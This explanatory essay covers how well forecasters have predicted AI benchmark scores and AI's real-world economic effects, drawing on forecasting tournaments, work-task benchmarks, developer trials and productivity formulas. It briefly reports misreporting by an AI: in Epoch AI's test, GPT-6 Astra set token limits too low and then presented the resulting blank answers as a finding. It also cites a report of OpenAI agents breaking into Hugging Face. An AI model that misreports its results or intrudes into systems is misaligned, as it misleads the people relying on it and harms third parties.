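An older tournament covered more questions. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each answer fell in Metaculus's predicted distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, answers should fall above the median about as often as below it.

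Prieto found no overall bias in the forecasts. But benchmark scores rose faster than Metaculus predicted, while computing hardware and the number of AI papers grew more slowly than predicted. The economic indicators also came in slightly below the forecasts, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

These results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto suggests this explanation but also gives reasons to doubt it. Some of the hardware questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and do little AI training. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

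The economic questions also had a weakness in what they measured, such as the market value of technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500. These depend on interest rates and investors' moods as well as on AI, so nearly unbiased forecasts of them are poor evidence that people can forecast AI's effects.

Metaculus forecasts were also not very accurate in this tournament. On the site's scoring scale, spreading probability evenly over all the allowed outcomes scores zero, and higher is better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all numerical questions on the site. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually far off. Forecasts for about two years ahead scored no worse than those for less than one year. This makes it less likely that effects are hard to forecast only because they take longer to appear, but few of these questions were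 about effects.

### When forecasters missed the benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 68%. The forecasters had considered such high scores extremely unlikely on both benchmarks. However, progress on recognising images altered to fool the model was slower than they expected.

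The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. When scores rise in jumps, a single deadline is a harsh and rather arbitrary test of a forecast.

Still, the timing only partly excuses the forecasters. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

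Forecasts were more accurate in the next round. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, were both well within the range he had thought likely. Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. Two benchmarks are a small sample, but at least some forecasters seem to have learned from the first miss.

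Experts also underestimated how soon AI would reach less formal milestones. In a mid-2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, they expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it, as Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out in 2023 on Planned Obsolescence. In a 2016 survey, experts had been too cautious about language and programming but too optimistic about games and robotics.

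The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. They worked through four stages over several months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

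By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They included questions on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY) and on the year in which AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*, superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result, which AI achieved in July 2025, surprised them most. Superforecasters had given it 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The four mistakes were not independent, however, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong on all four.

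The same people overestimated how quickly climate technology would come into use. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was about 0.01 million. These forecasts weren't about AI, but they fit the idea that people underestimate what AI can do in a test and overestimate how fast companies will build and pay for new technology.

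Individual XPT participants, including superforecasters, did not beat either of the two mechanical rules, no change and trend extension. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Both rules do well on such questions. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extension. These results cover all 38 questions together. On the AI benchmarks, a no-change forecast would have been far too low.

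### More recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). AI has quickly reached or nearly reached some of the panel's benchmark forecasts. In late 2025, experts predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

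The benchmark is small, so the experts may have been less wrong than a four-year miss suggests. As a reader commented under the article, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. A forecaster could have judged the pace of AI progress fairly well and still missed the score by 20 points.

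A better-measured case came in spring 2026, when LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, on METR's time horizon measure. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

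AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. It stopped taking forecasts in January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and nobody can score it properly until the year ends. Cotra has been checking her own 2026 forecasts. In January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. Within weeks, she thought over 100 hours was more likely.

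In August she graded ten less formal predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was much better at mathematics than she had expected, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's Olympiad. Progress in logistics roughly matched her predictions. She had thought an AI was unlikely to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and none had, though she couldn't tell whether one could manage a child's birthday party. Her predictions were more accurate for messy practical tasks than for a clean test, but they were all about what AI could do, not how many people would use it for those tasks.

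### Size, direction or data?

The table compares each forecast's error with that of a no-change forecast. The forecasts come from the 2025 survey and Steinhardt's first contest, and were made about a year ahead.

| Question | Error of no-change forecast | Error of actual forecast | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 38.7 points | 0.7 points | 98% |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 94% |
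| OSWorld, 2025 | 48.1 points | 12.6 points | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 25.9 points | 7.1 points | 73% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 47 points | 20 points | 57% |
| MMLU, 2022 | 24 points | 10.9 points | 55% |
| AI revenue, 2025 | $25.7 billion | $14.4 billion | 44% |
| MATH, 2022 | 43.4 points | 37.6 points | 13% |
| Public concern, 2025 | 0.175 points | 1.375 points | None: the error was eight times as large |

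The revenue forecast was worse than any of the 2025 benchmark forecasts, but much better than the one for MATH. It may be fairer to judge revenue by ratios, because it tends to grow by multiples. On that basis, the forecasters removed about two-thirds of the error, so they did better on revenue than on Cybench. Only public concern looks very different, since respondents would have done far better by assuming nothing would change. So the evidence that errors are larger for real-world effects comes mostly from one poll question.

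The direction of the errors differs more clearly. Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark gains, with a few exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified. On other quantities they have erred in both directions, even on similar questions. For example, Metaculus overestimated the growth of computing hardware, but XPT participants expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million. In 2023 Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A benchmark forecaster could correct for the usual error by raising her estimates a little, though in 2025 this would have made her forecast for SWE-bench Verified worse. No similar correction would have improved forecasts of both revenue and public concern, because those errors went in opposite directions.

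Epoch AI suspects that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. This is plausible for revenue, where the latest figure they had was months old. It doesn't explain the poor forecasts of public concern, because Gallup's recent figures were available and extending them would have given almost the right answer. It also doesn't explain why the forecasts for FrontierMath were good, even though the benchmark was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3.

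Practice may matter as much as data. People who forecast benchmarks can find out within a year how wrong they were, often on several benchmarks at once, and adjust. Steinhardt seems to have done this between his first two rounds. Forecasts of jobs or economic growth usually take longer to check, and it is harder to tell how much of the outcome AI caused.

None of these contests has yet scored the same people on both benchmarks and AI's effects on employment, growth or security. Revenue is the closest measure to those effects, but it shows what customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it. LEAP may soon allow a better comparison, because the survey with the LiveCodeBench Pro question also had experts predict what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies would have at most a year's experience. The median expert expected that share to stay near 7%, according to the Forecasting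 Research Institute. The first of those forecasts is for 2026. The XPT's questions on labour-force participation and on the share of US output from software and information services won't be resolved until 2030.

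## Why does a high score not show how much real work an AI can do?

In autumn 2025, researchers published two tests of AI on paid professional work. On GDPval, which OpenAI built, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on 47.6% of tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects. Both tests used real assignments and human judges, but they sampled different kinds of work. A forecaster who had seen only GDPval would have expected AI to take over such work much sooner than one who had seen only the Remote Labor Index.

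### What a test leaves out

GDPval resembles a job more than most benchmarks do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Many tasks come with files to read and require a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a human's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

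GDPval tasks come with the context supplied, but in a job, finding out what to do is often a large part of the work. To see how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. GDPval also excludes tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people.

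Most benchmarks leave out more than this because a computer has to grade them, which favours tasks with a definite right answer. OpenAI trained a model to grade GDPval, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so much of this work has no agreed right answer for a better grader to learn.

Even a perfect score on computer tasks would reflect only part of the work in most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick judges Anthropic's newest model to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he adds that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

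### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task on about 37% of its attempts (0.99^100). To complete it on 90% of attempts, the model would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. On a benchmark that tests single steps, that improvement would raise the score only from 99% to 99.9%, and most people would call the benchmark saturated.

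The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice they often cluster in certain tasks, as GPT-4o's did on τ-bench, which makes the overall success rate higher than calculated. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, it still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 57% of the tasks.

It also assumes that mistakes are permanent. A model that gets 99% of steps right and then detects and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% right the first time. Error correction can matter as much as accuracy, but it only works if the model can detect the mistake and undo it. For example, a model can easily detect a failed software test and rewrite the code, but it can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

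In its work on GDPval, GPT-5 made the simple mistake of leaving stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. OpenAI then told it to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting. It inspected its work in 97% of attempts, up from 15%, the black squares disappeared, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The model had been able to check its work all along, so a score can also understate what a firm could get from a model with better instructions.

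Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one attempt, or on the best of several. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency instead. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model gets full credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly on every attempt.

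The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On average, they were fully consistent on 85.8% of the groups. The most consistent model reached 92.4%, so it still made mistakes in about one group in 13. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

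These failure rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The difference between the single-attempt and consistent scores is more informative than either score alone, and it matters most to employers in work where nobody checks the output.

### The cost of checking

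If somebody does check the output, the checking takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much, using a simple procedure: an expert has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

where w is the share of tasks on which the model's work wins. A task took a human 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's attempt took 109 minutes. For GPT-5, which needed about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

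| Model | Share of tasks won | Speed-up, ignoring quality | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

The better models took longer to produce an answer, so their raw speed advantage shrank, but the speedup after counting review and rework grew because experts had to redo less of their work. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been faster without AI. With GPT-5's running time and these review times, a model has to win on about 28% of tasks to save any time. Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each task.

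Some of these assumptions understate the AI's usefulness. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. A firm might use that work as it is, or fix it faster than it could start over. Reviewers would also get faster with practice, and human work needs reviewing too.

However, the calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. The experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts, or a little under 2% of all its attempts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The average task cost $361 in wages. If 1.8% of attempts contained an uncaught mistake that cost $20,000, the expected loss would be $360 per task, which would cancel the entire saving.

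This is a calculation, and no one timed experts working this way. METR did time people at work, in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

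The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading and discarding code. They also knew their projects very well, so they were already fast, and the AI lacked much of what they knew. A developer new to the code might have gained more. The trial is therefore weak evidence about programmers in general, but it is good evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their own work, even whether it speeds them up or slows them down. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are open to the same error.

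METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR didn't trust these estimates, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the real saving was probably larger. METR decided to redesign the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, people become less willing to work without it, which makes its usefulness harder to measure.

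### Whole projects and ordinary office tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI can deliver a complete project. The projects include architecture, graphic design, 3D modelling, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

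The 2.5% in October 2025 came from an agent called Manus. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, found that 45.6% of failed submissions were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as truncated videos and empty folders. Agents could presumably have avoided some of the incomplete or malformed submissions by opening the files before sending them.

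The automation rate then rose quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A forecaster in July who extended the trend in a straight line would have predicted about 22% for November. Extending the log-odds instead would have given about a third, which is much closer but still too low. Neither trend was well established, because there were only two earlier points.

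These models differ much less in general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's capability index in October. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter that Fable 5.2 scored 174. Five points is about four months' progress at the recent rate, yet the automation rate was twice as high. In the steep middle of a benchmark's curve, a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in score.

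An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that clients could hand over 41.3% of their freelance work to an AI. Clients don't know in advance which projects will succeed, and they have no professional's version to compare the results with. Someone has to inspect every project and arrange for a person to do the ones the AI failed.

The rate also depends on which projects are in the sample. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in early November covering 11 fields, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. The best model scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPval is wrong to choose its fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact will be concentrated where customers can justify paying for the strongest models. Choosing fields by that standard is sensible for forecasting AI companies'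 revenue, but less useful for forecasting employment, because some of those fields, such as chip design, employ few people.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, where it knows exactly what standard it expects. In the first test, *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to AI agents. The agents failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

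In October 2026 Epoch AI tried again with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, with one attempt and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still calls this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

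The average share of requirements a model meets can rise a long way before people can stop checking its work, because each piece of work has to meet all of them. If a model independently meets each of ten requirements 65% of the time, about 1% of its work will meet them all. At 82% per requirement, the share rises to 14%, and at 97% to 74%. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, but this pattern helps explain how scores can improve for a long time with little effect on staffing and then have a large effect fairly suddenly.

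One of the failures shows why self-checking isn't always enough. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Rereading the document would not have helped unless GPT-6 Astra had flagged the result as suspicious.

Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult but makes the average score understate progress.

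Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to stick with their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check itself. The tasks were few and came from one organisation, so the exact gap between the two models may not hold elsewhere.

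### Do benchmark scores predict economic tasks?

If ordinary benchmarks predicted performance on economic tasks, forecasters could do without most of these expensive tests. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether they do. They had language models write questions that workers in 43 of GDPval's occupations might ask, and used another language model to judge the answers. The questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, while they estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000.

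They then ranked AI models on both tests within each occupation. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. In most comparisons, the synthetic questions predicted GDPval results at least as well as general capability benchmarks did. But Wan and colleagues evaluated only ten models, so a correlation could change considerably if a few models changed rank.

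Zhu used many more models and a stricter test. Four of his twelve benchmarks are economic: GDPval, two tests of customer service and one of work in a computer terminal. He hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, while using several factors explained 81%. These figures combine all four economic benchmarks, so GDPval alone may be more or less predictable. Zhu also found that the four did not form a distinct group once he adjusted for release date.

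So the economic benchmarks seem to measure mostly the same thing as the academic ones, but there are two reasons for caution. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he left the other three among the predictors, so he did not test whether academic scores alone could predict it. Also, release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the economic scores. This is fine for a forecaster who wants to know roughly how next year's models will score, but less helpful to a firm choosing between two models released in the same month.

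A high correlation also doesn't show whether the work is good enough to use. The GDPval scores in Zhu's data are Elo ratings, which show how often one model beats another. For example, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 led Fable 5 by over 100 points on a version of GDPval. A 100-point lead means graders would prefer its work about 64% of the time, but a client might still reject both models' work.

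People disagree about how much this matters. In its February 2026 report on "economic value" benchmarks, Epoch AI expects AI to become more economically useful as scores on these benchmarks rise, but considers the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. An optimist could add that if one general ability drives performance on every test so far, it probably also drives performance at work, and the remaining obstacles will shrink as that ability improves. Results on the Remote Labor Index fit this view, rising from almost nothing to 41.3% in about a year while the general index also rose.

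Sceptics reply that the tests resemble one another partly because they leave out the same things. Wan and colleagues estimate that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on many work tasks, but people use Claude little or not at all for 79% of those tasks. The obstacles they identify include privacy rules and software that the AI can't access. Nearly every benchmark gives the model all the files it needs, so a model could get a perfect score without being any closer to overcoming these obstacles.

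Both views are compatible with the correlations, because Zhu, like Wan and colleagues, compares tests with other tests. Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. METR's trials measure work, but they compare AI with no AI, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring model saves more time. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign workers to models with different scores and time them on the same kinds of task.

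## Why can the same AI capability lead to very different outcomes?

Even if we could measure perfectly how well AI does real work, its effect on an economy would remain uncertain. The same AI models are available across Europe, yet researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity over five years by about 2% in Luxembourg and by less than 0.5% in Romania. Much of the gap arises because Luxembourg has more office jobs, especially in finance, where AI can help with more tasks. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects this estimate and 13 others.

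A country's mix of jobs is easy to look up, but it is harder to predict how far AI use will spread, which parts of the work will stay slow, how people will respond, and whether the effects will change how AI itself develops.

### How far and how fast use spreads

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as fewer people are left who would benefit. A common formula is

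share of use = ceiling / (1 + k × exp(−rt))

where k sets the starting share, r the speed, and t is the number of years. In the early years, the ceiling has very little influence on the curve. Suppose AI assists 3% of work hours today and r is 0.5. After two years the share would be 7.0% if the ceiling is 30%, and 7.7% if the ceiling is 90%. After ten years it would be 28% or 75%. Two years of good data might not be enough to tell these futures apart.

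Estimates of AI use also depend on what is counted. According to Cunningham's notes on a European Central Bank study from early 2025, 75% of large firms in the euro area used AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of US work hours in 2024. Use has presumably grown since then. A firm can count as a user if one team has a chatbot, so a forecaster who looked only at large firms might think that AI had almost finished spreading, while one who looked at hours would think it had barely started.

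Most of the delay between a technology's first use and its full benefit comes from reorganising the work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The larger gains came after they rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine. Goldman Sachs, whose 2023 forecast Cunningham also summarises, found that productivity booms have typically begun about 20 years after a breakthrough, once around half of businesses had adopted it.

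Laws can slow adoption too. The IMF researchers calculated that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together cut Europe's productivity gains by over 30%. They assumed these rules would halve AI's usefulness for the work they cover, so the figure illustrates how much regulation could matter rather than measuring its effect.

In fields where mistakes are dangerous, users also need good reason to trust a system. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that such fields adopt AI decades after it is invented, and that many of the models they use are simple regressions. One of their examples is the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of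 cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital may reasonably be slow to buy another tool after that, even a much better one.

### The parts that stay slow

If AI makes half of a job ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The table gives the result for different values.

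| Share of the job that AI speeds up | If that part becomes 10 times faster | If that part becomes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

When AI covers half of a job, making it another ten times faster at that half helps far less than having it cover more of the job. A benchmark made of tasks that AI can already attempt may therefore show huge gains while the whole job speeds up very little. The table shows another reason why effects could arrive late and then grow quickly. If AI does its part of the job 100 times faster, increasing that part from 90% to 99% of the job raises the overall speed-up from 9 times to 50 times.

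The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. A firm that can write reports for almost nothing may hold fewer meetings to discuss them, which would make the job faster than the formula predicts. It may also ask for more reports, which would add reading time.

Something similar can happen to a whole economy. As AI makes some industries more productive, their prices fall, and people spend more of their income on things that are still expensive, such as care. Industries where productivity grows slowly then make up a larger share of the economy and hold back its average growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and the OECD's forecasts, which Cunningham summarises, count it as reducing AI's total gain. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues seem to expect something like it. They predicted that if AI advances rapidly, care and service jobs would grow from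 46% of the US labour force in 2025 to 57% by 2050.

### How people respond

Suppose AI makes a service 1.8 times faster to provide, so that it needs 55% as much labour, and the price falls by the same proportion. If customers buy 35% more of it, the industry needs about 26% fewer workers. If they buy 82% more, employment stays the same. If they buy 145% more, the industry needs 35% more workers. The AI is the same in all three cases, and whether the industry gains or loses jobs depends entirely on how much more customers buy.

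It would be hard to learn from any test of AI whether demand for a service will grow enough to offset the labour that automation saves. There is some evidence that it can. Cunningham notes that the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel cite data from French firms in which automation raised the demand for labour, both within firms and across industries. But that evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation, and the effect probably differs between services. For example, people may want far more software as it gets cheaper but are unlikely to want many more tax returns.

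Competition also affects who benefits. The first law firm to save money with AI can keep the savings as profit. Once its rivals have the same AI, they will probably compete on price, and clients will get most of the gain. A forecast of the firm's profits could then be badly wrong even if the forecast of its productivity was right.

In security, attackers and defenders may have the same AI. The harm depends partly on whether defenders repair weaknesses before attackers use them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also argues for resilience, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

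Slow adoption offers less protection against cyberattacks than it does in the labour market. Millions of people have to change how they work before AI noticeably raises productivity, but a serious cyberattack may take only one capable group. Someone can therefore expect gradual economic effects and still worry about sudden harm. The Knight Institute essay responds to a critic with roughly this view, who thinks AI has so far affected the economy like a normal technology but is much more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological risks.

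### When effects change their own causes

Feedback could make the largest difference in AI research. Suppose each generation of AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive as the one before, but each improvement takes 1.3 times as much work as the last because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Each generation then takes 87% as long to develop as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about three months. But if each improvement takes 1.7 times as much work as the last, the tenth generation takes about three years.

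So whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a modest difference in one number, which researchers can't yet measure well. The bottleneck formula applies to research too. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, even instant thinking and coding would only double its speed, unless the company buys more chips. But this feedback doesn't depend on wide adoption. A few AI companies could automate much of their own research while most hospitals and law firms barely used AI.

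Some researchers expect feedback across the whole economy. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examines whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. Growth sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, and one explanation is that more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers might restore the loop, because an economy could turn its extra output into more AI workers.

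People's reactions to a forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In December 1960, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was a "certainty" that some nuclear bombs would be "going off" within ten years at most (Lin, 2026, *Intelligence as Infrastructure*). No country used one in war in that time. Snow may simply have been overconfident, or warnings like his may have pushed governments towards arms control and so helped prevent what he predicted, but a single case can't show which explanation is right.

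Warnings are hard to score when people act on them. Suppose a forecaster gives a major attack a 60% chance, the government responds with measures that reduce the risk to 15%, and no attack happens. Her Brier score is 0.36, worse than if she had said 50%, even though she may have been right about the danger. Asking her for two conditional forecasts, one with the measures and one without, would be fairer, but only one of them could be scored.

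Not all warnings lead to action. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, safety concerns took over the AI debate in September 2026. This was prompted by two events: OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, publicly resigned. By Sinha's count, something like this has happened at least once a year since 2023. If public attention comes and goes like that, warnings may not change the outcome even when they change the debate.

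Governments may also wait for visible harm. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave a universal basic income less than a 1% chance of becoming US policy by the end of 2026. Some respondents thought early action unlikely because AI had not yet caused enough disruption. If they are right, governments will respond more to actual job losses than to forecasts of them.

### Which uncertainty matters most?

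Suppose a forecaster estimates AI's effect on output by multiplying three quantities: its capability, how widely people adopt it, and the effect of each use. She thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that her estimate of capability is within a factor of 1.2 of the truth. For adoption the factor is 2, and for the effect per use it is 3. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms:

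√((ln 1.2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.31

The exponential of 1.31 is about 3.7, so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.7 in either direction. If her central estimate is a 1% rise in output, the likely range is from about 0.3% to 3.7%.

Perfect knowledge of capability would only reduce the factor from 3.71 to 3.67, while perfect knowledge of adoption would reduce it to 3.0 and perfect knowledge of the effect per use to 2.0. For a forecast one or two years ahead, she should therefore probably spend her time studying how people use AI rather than predicting the next benchmark score.

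Two estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ about tenfold, though neither depends on how fast AI will improve. Daron Acemoglu of MIT assumed that AI could affect 20% of US tasks, that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and that each would save 27% of its labour cost. He concluded that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that more labour or capital doesn't explain. Aghion and Bunel used the same approach but interpreted the evidence on each input differently, and their median estimate was 0.68 points.

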